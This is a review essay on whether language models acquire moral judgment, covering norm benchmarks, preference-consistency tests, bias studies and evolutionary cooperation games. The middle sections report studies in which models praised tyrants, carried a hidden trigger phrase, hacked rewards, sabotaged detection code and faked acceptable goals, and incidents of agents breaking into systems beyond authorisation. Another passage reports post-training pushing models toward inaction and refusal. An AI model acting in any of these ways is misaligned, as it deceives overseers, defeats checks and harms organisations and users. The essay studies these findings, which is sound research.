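| Moral concordance | Behave in line with widely accepted moral principles |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the morally relevant details of a situation |
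| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values in different situations |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own uncertainty |
| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving ethically under attack or stress |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds for relying on it |
| Corrigibility | Respond to correction and retraining |
| Partial transparency | Offer useful insight into its decisions |
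| Functional autonomy | Handle moral tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Find sound answers to new dilemmas and, ideally, criticise bad norms |

Brophy expects critics to call this "moral fakery". He accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He points out that people often reach a moral judgment by intuition and find reasons for it afterwards, and he is willing to accept the same from a machine. He uses the term sound confabulation for an explanation that justifies a model's decision well but may not describe how the model reached it.

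May would not count this as competence, and the difference could matter in practice. Suppose a model has to choose between two patients for a donated kidney. It chooses Ms Adams and cites her greater medical need, which is a good reason, but it actually chose her because her name came first. If the names were reversed, it would choose the other patient and cite a different good reason, and no one could tell from its explanation that the order had decided the choice.

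Brophy's criteria could still be used to identify the fault, because a model that switched patients would fail on context sensitivity and normative integrity. Finding it would require the kind of test that Haas and colleagues propose, which changes only the order of the names. The two approaches therefore define understanding differently but require much the same tests. Brophy admits that several of his criteria, including moral imagination and corrigibility, are hard to measure precisely in the real world.

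### Judging what to do from video

First-person video is closer than written cases to what an agent with a body would have to interpret. Researchers have used it to test whether models know the norms of shared physical spaces.

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) expected models to find this difficult. In *EgoNormia*, they argued that people learn such norms through feedback and trial and error, while models learn from web data that contains few examples of this kind of reasoning. They produced 1,853 multiple-choice questions from clips in Ego4D, a collection of videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. Models drafted the options, and two people checked each question.

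In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Stepping in to help would be cooperative but unsafe, and the approved answer is to reach dry ground first. A model had to choose the best of five actions and the best justification for it. These are the percentages of questions on which both choices were right:

| Who answered | Both choices right |
|---|---|
| People | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model | 53.7% |
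| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Always choosing the same option | 25.3% |

In a sample of 100 tasks, over 70% of the models' errors were failures of reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% were failures to perceive the scene correctly. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

The gap doesn't show that models need to learn by acting, because Rezaei and colleagues did not test a model that had learned that way. One of their experiments suggests that further examples can help a model that has gained no experience of its own. When they gave GPT-4o five relevant examples from the collection along with each question, it scored 49.2%, compared with 41.3% when they chose the examples at random.

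The researchers also gave some models a written description in place of the video. The best, o3-mini, scored 41.5%, and the researchers took this as proof that language can't fully capture things such as spatial relationships and visible emotion. That conclusion is too strong because Gemini 1.5 Flash, a relatively weak model, wrote the descriptions and may have left out important details.

Lazar's lab questioned whether the approved answers were right. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review the labels. The reviewers often disagreed with them, in many cases because a label gave too little weight to safety or coordination. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer was to rake up the grass clippings. The reviewers thought the person should keep mowing the current strip, perhaps slowing down near the edge.

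If the reviewers are right, some of the models' "errors" were reasonable choices. But the labels can't be arbitrary, because people matched them 92.4% of the time. Perhaps people could work out which of the five options was the expected answer, even when they would have done something else themselves.

NoRA removes the options. A model sees frames from about five seconds of video and proposes what to do next, giving visible facts and reasons for each action. People spent 30 to 45 minutes annotating each of 190 clips in the same way, and a language model annotated another 1,230. The score for a clip is

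R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

where Q_A measures agreement with the annotators on actions, Q_F on visible facts, and Q_S on which facts and reasons support which action. Multiplying them makes it hard to do well with only part of the answer. A model with 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.1 for support would get 0.43, although its simple average is 0.63.

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models that Li and colleagues compared, with an average of 0.385. They warn against reading this as a percentage of competence, because the annotations don't include every reasonable action. Even two annotators working on the same clips agreed less about which action to choose (0.61) than about the facts (0.82) or the reasons (0.91).

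A small trial with people also shows that a low NoRA score is weak evidence of poor judgment. Three participants each named one action for 30 clips, and their agreement with the annotators averaged only 0.257. Models that gave a quick answer averaged between 0.281 and 0.386 on a similar measure. This wasn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that models are better than people.

In one badminton clip, the person wearing the camera has picked up the shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, predicted a serve across the net. The prediction fit the game but not the interaction between the two people, which is the kind of thing Wallach thought a social agent would need to notice.

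### What judgment needed and what action may need

Language models can judge written cases well without a body or a social life of their own, but they do need theory of mind. A model that couldn't keep track of what people know and want would often misjudge a lie or a broken promise. Wallach suspected that this ability might depend on emotion, a body and social skill, but models seem to have learned much of it from text, along with much of the ability to recognise emotions.

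Whether a model needs emotions to make moral judgments is harder to settle. Developers did not set out to give models feelings, and if models have none, feelings are unnecessary for moral judgment too. But nobody has a reliable test for feeling in a machine. Models also learned from text written by people who had bodies, friends and regrets, so their moral judgment may still depend on someone's moral experience, even if it doesn't have to be their own.

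None of this evidence covers action in the physical world. Brophy points to ELLMER and Google's Gemini Robotics, two systems in which language models control robots, but his own demonstration of moral reasoning consists of GPT-4o's written answers about an imaginary driverless bus. NoRA also does not test whether a model can change course when someone corrects it.

A care robot lifting a patient out of bed might have to notice that she has stiffened, stop before it hurts her, and find out from her what is wrong. The EgoNormia and NoRA tests include nothing like this, because nobody in their scenes can react to what the model decides to do.

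## Whether learned moral judgment is consistent and guides conduct

A language model can judge one case well and contradict itself on the next, or act against its own judgment when it has a task to finish. The three readings of the outcome differ most in what they predict about consistency and conduct. If learning from human examples succeeded, a model's judgments should be consistent with one another and guide its actions. If written principles were essential, its judgments should be least stable where no principle applies. If text cannot replace moral experience, models should be better at discussing right and wrong than at acting rightly.

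### Forced choices

Economists test whether someone's preferences are consistent by offering many pairs of options and checking whether the choices fit a single ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this test on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

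They then looked for numbers that would explain all the choices at once. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for some wavering. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When such numbers also predict choices that played no part in the fitting, the preferences behave as if they came from one underlying order.

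A more direct test is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop real value systems, and that these become more coherent as models grow.

However, combining the two orders hides position bias. A model that always picks the first option will choose x half the time, so this method records it as indifferent between x and y, even though it may have no view about them.

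### The ladder test

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a researcher can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices. They think the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of whatever makes A worth choosing. If it picks B over A+ but prefers A+ to A, its preferences form a cycle.

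They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations on each, three worse and three better. Together with the original, these form a ladder of seven steps. In one ladder, the original is a person being happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a sensible order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all the checks.

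Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half of the trials. For each ladder and fixed statement, this gives seven win rates, one per step. If a model is consistent, the win rate should never fall as the steps improve. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was inconsistent when the fixed statement was that one alligator is saved from death. It chose the person's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

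The score is the share of these seven-point curves that never fall. Each model has 3,000 curves, one for every combination of a ladder and a fixed statement, so the average score of 59.5% means that about 1,785 curves had no reversal. A curve fails if a better step wins even one trial fewer than the step below it, so the score does not mean that 40% of the choices were inconsistent. If reversals were independent and equally likely for every pair of adjacent steps, a score of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of those pairs were in order.

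Six of the models answered both with and without reasoning first:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and without reasoning it also did worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 60.0%. Reasoning improved the results of every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

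When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so confusion about the ladders did not cause the faults. The models ranked more happiness above less, but their choices did not reliably reflect that ranking when they compared each amount with something else.

A high score can be misleading because a flat curve also passes. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's win rates hardly changed from step to step, and only 58.0% of its curves rose reliably when it reasoned, compared with 81.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of its consistency may therefore come from choices that no improvement in the ladder statement could change. Such choices are sensible if the alternative is saving many lives, but less so if the model is ignoring the improvement.

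The GLM-4.5 base model scored lowest, at 10.1%, but *Incoherent Values?* scored it from its internal probabilities and the other models from counted answers. A tie passes, and ties are common between counts out of 20 but very rare between probabilities, so even the smallest dip in the base model's probabilities counts as a failure. This weakens a web summary's claim that the low score strongly supports the idea behind the persona selection model, which is that post-training selects one of a base model's many characters.

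The base model's curves also rose reliably in 87.4% of cases. Seven different numbers in random order would rise all the way only once in 5,040 times, so 10% is far better than chance. The base model seems to have had a general but very noisy sense of what was better. Post-training probably makes choices steadier, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

Only some of the ladders are about morality; 29 concern American politics and 15 personal finances. Ajayi and colleagues also report low scores on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data on these subjects. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

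### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether language models are consistent when a choice is plainly moral. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast which of two violations was worse. Each violation was described in one sentence and involved one of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers repeated the comparisons at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in all.

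The researchers read the probability a model gave to each answer directly and checked whether the 21 probabilities in each set were consistent with a single ranking of the seven violations. Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed a lenient test, which required the model to give the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50% in every comparison. Coin flips would produce such a ranking about once in 416 attempts, so the models' choices were much more consistent than chance. When the researchers raised the threshold to 90%, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

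A model might have a good reason not to keep to one ranking, since Haas and colleagues have argued that a model with many users should accommodate differing moral commitments. It could draw on a different ranking each time, with each ranking consistent. In that case, if it always judged disloyalty worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than unfairness, it would also always judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. If it did so only 50% of the time, a mixture of consistent rankings could not explain its judgments. Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with such a mixture.

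The most damaging result is that reversing which violation came first changed the ranking, or the particular cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad after the reversal. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but it gave the same result in both orders at only three of the six severity levels.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the disorder mostly disappeared. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over order, so some of the coherence they found may come from averaging.

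The models answered without reasoning, and the ladder results suggest that reasoning would improve their scores. The study left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide the necessary probabilities. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) had already reported cycles among values such as conformity and self-direction in nearly all the models it covered. The later tests show that this fault persisted in models available in early 2026, but they don't cover models released later that year.

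### Wording and mood

An inconsistency matters more in practice when it changes the advice someone receives. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of several hundred people. People often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did and usually favoured doing nothing.

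They also found that most models, unlike the human participants, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose a woman learns that her friend's husband is having an affair. A model with this bias might answer "no" when she asks whether she should tell her friend, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep it to herself. An earlier version of the study mentions GPT-4o as an exception.

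Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the human participants showed neither bias in these cases. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

The ladder test suggests that post-training makes a model's preferences steadier, but post-training may also teach the model to prefer inaction, which complicates the case for learning. One possible reason is that models trained to refuse harmful requests learn that refusing is usually safe. The refusals to help people get around unjust rules would fit the same pattern.

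Irrelevant details can change a model's verdict too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues placed 60 short texts and images before unrelated moral questions. The texts and images were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, with subjects such as a picnic or a bad smell. Some questions had an obvious right answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run driver. On these questions, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, would choose the right action. The average drop was more than 30 percentage points.

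The other models were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. Unpleasant texts lowered all four models' scores when the right choice was obvious. GPT-4.1, by far the largest, was less sensitive elsewhere, and its judgments of other people's behaviour did not change reliably. Images had a much weaker effect, around one percentage point. The 30-point figure comes from one small model, so we can't assume it is typical of the systems most people use.

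Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them worse. Reasoning reduced the effect in the easy cases but did not remove it. In one chain of reasoning, Qwen3 4B wrote that an earlier unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, then turned to what such a person was likely to do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that in the stories models learn from, people rarely behave well under bad conditions. If so, a model trained to predict text may confuse what a person would do with what a person should do.

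This is some of the best evidence that learning from text has a characteristic weakness, but it does not show that moral experience would correct it.

### Stronger preferences than people's

Models can also agree with people about what matters but give it more weight. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on similar scenarios, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma from 2023 and 2024.

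Each preference is the difference a feature makes to a group's chance of being spared. People's preference for saving more lives was about 0.6, which means sparing the larger of two groups about 80% of the time. GPT-4's was above 0.9, or about 95%. GPT-4's preference for sparing women was 0.4, while people's was 0.1. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had already found that four earlier models seemed more uncompromising than people.

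Larger open models were generally closer to human preferences, but updates did not reliably bring a model closer. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured a car's passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), while a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7).

The human figure in this comparison is an average over a very large number of people who disagreed, so it doesn't measure how rigid each person was. If 80% of them always saved the larger group and 20% never did, the average would be 0.6, although every person would be more rigid than GPT-4. The results show that a model does not reproduce the spread of human opinion, which is a fault in a system that advises millions of people, but they don't show that it is more extreme than an individual.

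Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments, obtained with such labels, could not be upheld. The exact sizes of the exaggerated preferences are therefore doubtful, and the sensitivity to labels is another inconsistency.

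### Stated values and concrete verdicts

Researchers noticed early on that a model's general values might not match its specific judgments. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave models two questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people. One asks which considerations matter when deciding what is right or wrong, and the other asks how wrong particular acts are. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produced usable answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as gaps between the models' abstract principles and their judgments of concrete cases.

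Both models are long out of date, but Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* later described a similar gap in leading models, which said they felt conflicted about difficult trade-offs and then made sweeping, decisive choices. This is not strong evidence of hypocrisy, because a person can also find a choice hard and make it firmly, especially when the question requires an answer.

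These studies still compare one kind of answer with another. Shaw and colleagues cite other studies that have found a "value-action gap" between the values models state and the values their choices imply. To find out whether learned judgment guides conduct, researchers have to examine how training changes behaviour outside the training tasks and how models act as agents.

### How bad habits spread

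In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples did not discuss ethics or how an AI should treat people.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how someone might cure boredom. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people. Some included praise for tyrants or claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. A later version of the study, published in Nature in 2026, reports rates of up to 50% for some models.

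As a control, another copy of GPT-4o learned to write the same insecure code from examples in which the user requested it for teaching a computer security class. That copy remained almost entirely harmless. The broad change in the first copy therefore came from examples in which the assistant betrayed a user who trusted it, not from the flawed code itself.

This result would be surprising if models lacked moral understanding. The effects of the training spread because the network associated one kind of dishonesty with other kinds of bad conduct, an association it had presumably learned from human writing. The same knowledge that lets a model recognise a betrayal can make its conduct worse in general when it is trained to imitate betrayal or rewarded for it.

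In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation. They compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found a feature linked to morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Changing this feature made the bad behaviour stronger or weaker. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. The researchers also produced the effect by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers. These results fit the persona selection model's account of such training.

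Ordinary testing can miss the change. Betley and colleagues trained another copy to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. This copy answered other questions badly only when they contained the phrase, so someone who did not know the phrase would have judged the model safe.

### When cheating pays

Betley and colleagues gave their model bad examples on purpose. Anthropic then studied what happens when a model finds its own way to cheat through reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a programming model might make a test pass without solving the problem.

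In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that Anthropic had used and that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Around the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded.

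The model cooperated with people whose aims were harmful, and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it pretended to have acceptable ones in half of its responses, according to its private reasoning. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in that setting, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

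The model in this experiment learned by acting and collecting rewards, as the 2000s idea proposed, but it learned the wrong lesson. Its rewards were for passing tests, whereas Wallach wanted rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. But any developer who rewards good conduct has to measure it somehow, and an agent that learns to satisfy the measure without behaving well may learn the same lesson.

During training, the researchers added a short instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards and most of the actions were the same, but the model was now doing what its instructions allowed instead of breaking a rule. This difference helps to explain the wider misconduct.

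This result favours the hybrid reading most, because a few written words determined what the model learned from thousands of rewarded attempts, much as the documents did in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment. The words could have this effect only because the model already understood permission and cheating, which also supports part of the case for learning from text.

The experiment shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating would work. A developer who notices the cheating can fix the tasks or use an instruction like the one the researchers used.

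### Agents outside their limits

In 2026, agents from more than one developer took actions they were not authorised to take, without being in an experiment designed to provoke this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly.

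Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The evaluations asked agents to attack computer systems, and some of the agents may have mistaken a real system for part of the exercise, so their actions don't establish that these models acted against their own moral judgment. Testing for that gap would require describing the same situation to the same model and asking whether the action was permissible. An answer of no would show that the model's judgment had failed to guide its conduct, while a yes would show that the judgment itself was wrong.

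Either answer would count against the claim that learning from human examples has already succeeded, because respecting limits set by other people is an ordinary part of morality and human writing contains many examples of it. The incidents also count against an optimistic version of the hybrid reading, since OpenAI and Anthropic use written principles as well as human examples. Li and colleagues' email agents behaved much better after training on principles, but they worked in a small simulated company where they had little opportunity to do anything unforeseen.

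The incidents are compatible with the view that agents need moral experience of the kind Wallach described, but they do not establish it. A simpler possible explanation is that developers rewarded success at tasks more consistently than restraint.

### People are inconsistent too

One reply is that nobody holds people to such a standard. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgments change with the order and wording of questions, but leave open whether these effects are larger in models. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near a pleasant smell and people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Some philosophers have concluded from such results that stable character explains much less of human behaviour than most people think, although others dispute the experiments.

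People also act against their own judgment, which philosophers since Aristotle have discussed as weakness of will. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors in the United States. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal, and overall they behaved no better than their colleagues.

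This reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands perfect consistency before crediting a machine with moral judgment. Allen and colleagues knew how unreliable moral training is with people, so a machine that learned imperfectly would not have surprised them.

How far the reply goes depends on the human baseline, and the studies differ in what they provide:

| Test | Human comparison |
|---|---|
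| Ladders | None |
| Choosing the worse wrong | Earlier research found people's moral rankings consistent, but it pooled repeated answers |
| Omission bias | People show it too, but less strongly |
| Bias towards "no" | People in the same study did not show it |
| Irrelevant mood | Similar effects in some psychological experiments |
| Driverless cars | An average over people who disagree with each other |

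The ladder test needs a human baseline most. A person who compared hundreds of pairs of statements would surely make some reversals, perhaps through boredom, and nobody knows whether they would score 60% or 95%. Until someone tests people this way, the scores are better for comparing models with each other than for deciding whether models are less coherent than people.

The first of three remaining differences between models and people is that some of the models' faults have no close human counterpart. A friend who advised against both telling the truth and keeping quiet would notice the contradiction, or the person asking would point it out, but a model that answers the two questions in separate conversations cannot detect it.

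Every copy of a model also has the same faults. When one person's advice favors inaction too much, advice from other people may balance it, but a widely used model gives the same biased advice to everyone who asks. An update can change that advice for all of them overnight.

A language model's character can also change quickly. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of careless code led it to express something like admiration for tyrants, and a few hundred good examples could undo such damage. A programmer who writes careless code for a week does not usually change in this way, because a person's moral habits are harder to form and harder to lose. Language models have learned to make many of the judgments that people make, but so far without the stability that lets people predict how someone they know will act.

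## Evolution and staged development as ways to teach machines morality

People get their moral habits from evolution, which gave the species some of its social dispositions, and from childhood, when they acquire the morality of the adults around them over years. Machine ethicists of the 2000s hoped to imitate both. Developers of language models have used neither in the form those ethicists proposed, and either might have given the models some of the stability they lack.

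### What evolution was expected to supply

The case for evolution began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors score less than two cooperators. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, points out that a contract no court will enforce has the same structure. His example is plea bargaining in Germany, which was practiced at the time although it was not permitted, so a judge could ignore the deal.

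The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play the game repeatedly against each other. The simplest program, tit for tat, won both of his tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Peter Danielson, the philosopher who later reviewed *Moral Machines*, spent most of a weekend writing a program he was sure would beat tit for tat, but it didn't.

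In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied the game to natural selection, where a strategy that scores well leaves more descendants. They showed that tit for tat can resist invaders once it is common, if players are likely enough to meet again. Suppose the chance of another round is w. A player who defects against tit for tat and then cooperates gets 5 points and then 0. A player who cooperates both times gets 3 points and, with probability w, another 3. Cooperating is better when 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w has to be above two thirds.

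Danielson regarded this as enlightened selfishness, because the players cooperate only to protect their future earnings. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he looked for cooperation between players who would never meet again. His programs could read each other's strategies before moving, so they could base their choice on the other player's disposition instead of its record. Some of these moral programs did better than amoral competitors. He continued this work in *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution* (1998), a collection he edited. His own chapter was about genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs and keeps the ones that do best.

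### How visible dispositions let cooperation spread

A small example shows why reading dispositions helps. Suppose a share x of a population cooperates only with players who will cooperate in return, and the rest always defect. Players meet once, at random, and can see each other's dispositions.

A conditional cooperator gets 3 points from its own kind and 1 point from a defector, because it defects too. Its average is

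3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x

A defector gets 1 point from everyone, so the conditional cooperators do better however few they are. If they make up 10% of the population, they average 1.2 points, and selection will increase their share.

Now suppose they sometimes misjudge people. With probability e, a conditional cooperator takes a defector for a cooperator, but it never misjudges its own kind. Each mistake costs it a point and gives the defector 5 instead of 1. The averages become

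- conditional cooperators: 3x + (1 − x)(1 − e)
- defectors: 1 + 4ex

Conditional cooperators spread only when their share of the population is greater than e/(2 − 3e), where e is their error rate. This threshold is about 6% if e is 0.1 and about 27% if e is 0.3. If e is 0.5, they are guessing and cannot spread.

Animals can sometimes cooperate without recognising individual partners. Philipps describes large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth in one place, which both species recognise, but would eat the same fish elsewhere.

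### Survival of the most moral

Wallach doubted that anyone could specify the survival of the "most moral", and the example supports him. It selects players by their points, and those that spread help partners who can help them back.

An infant or a badly injured animal can't return help. In the game, such a partner is like a player who can never cooperate, so helping it earns 0 points and refusing earns 1. Selection would gradually remove players that helped anyway, leaving players that reciprocate but have no concern for the helpless.

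Danielson found that selection could favour a harsher strategy than the conditional cooperator that the philosopher David Gauthier had proposed. Gauthier's conditional cooperator cooperates with players who always cooperate, while Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits them. If one player in ten always cooperates, the reciprocal cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3 in a tenth of its games, which puts it ahead by an average of 0.2 points per game.

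Gauthier called this strategy a "moral monster". Danielson replied that defectors survive by preying on trusting players, so a society that stops protecting trusting players will also get rid of its defectors. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. By the same reasoning, he says, a society should drive out asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

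An engineer who evolves moral agents also settles part of their morality by choosing which games they play. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Philipps gives the example of two farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. Each would like the other to repair it before a storm, but if neither does, both fields flood. A bully who gives way to tough opponents and pushes soft ones around does well in this game, though the same behaviour would be irrational in a prisoner's dilemma.

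In his encyclopedia entry on artificial morality, Danielson acknowledges that such experiments tend to favour reciprocity and fairness "at the expense of altruism". He also notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player would gain by being the only one to change. The fact that a norm can survive is therefore weak evidence that it is the right one. In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), Danielson made different kinds of reciprocal players compete with each other. Some populations went through unstable cycles, and others developed hierarchies in which cooperators exploited other cooperators.

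Evolution is still useful despite these results. Danielson argues that altruism alone will not solve common social dilemmas, and the trusting players in his own simulations show why. An evolutionary experiment can test whether a decent disposition would survive among less decent ones, which matters for an agent that deals with strangers, but it can't establish which disposition is decent.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, still considers evolution the most promising route. On this view, a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Designed machines generally fail the second condition because their morality comes from their designers, whereas an artificial organism might evolve a morality of its own. Gudmunsen hopes such organisms would provide a non-human perspective for checking human moral theories.

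A language model learned its morality from human writing, so it could hardly provide a morality independent of ours. But such independence is a doubtful advantage in a machine that will look after people, especially if the machine evolved under rules like those in the example. The 2000s definition of an artificial moral agent also didn't require the agent to be responsible.

### Cooperation across generations of language models

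Researchers have since tried a form of evolution on language models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, a donor decides how much to give a recipient, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. But donors can see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, along with similar information about a short chain of earlier partners.

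After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. The model's parameters never change, so only the written strategies, each a sentence or two long, evolve.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. On average, only groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative. In one sample of their strategies, a first-generation agent planned to open with a gift of 40% of its resources. A tenth-generation agent planned to open with 62% and to give less to anyone whose last gift was under 24%. Over the same period, the opening gift in a sample of GPT-4o's strategies fell from 20% to 6%. Cooperation rose in several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and then collapsed.

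Claude failed to produce a cooperative community in two of five groups, so Vallinder and Hughes's claim that it does so reliably is too strong. In the first generation, agents in those two groups gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the groups that succeeded. These figures might reflect a threshold like the one in the worked example, but five runs are too few to establish one.

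In a second version, donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average than they did without the option. Gemini's agents did it in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer.

Although Kilov and colleagues had found GPT-4o better than people at identifying what mattered morally in published stories, its agents did not form a cooperative group in this experiment. But the agents were told to maximise their own resources, so the experiment tested whether they could see the long-term value of cooperating more than whether they cared about each other.

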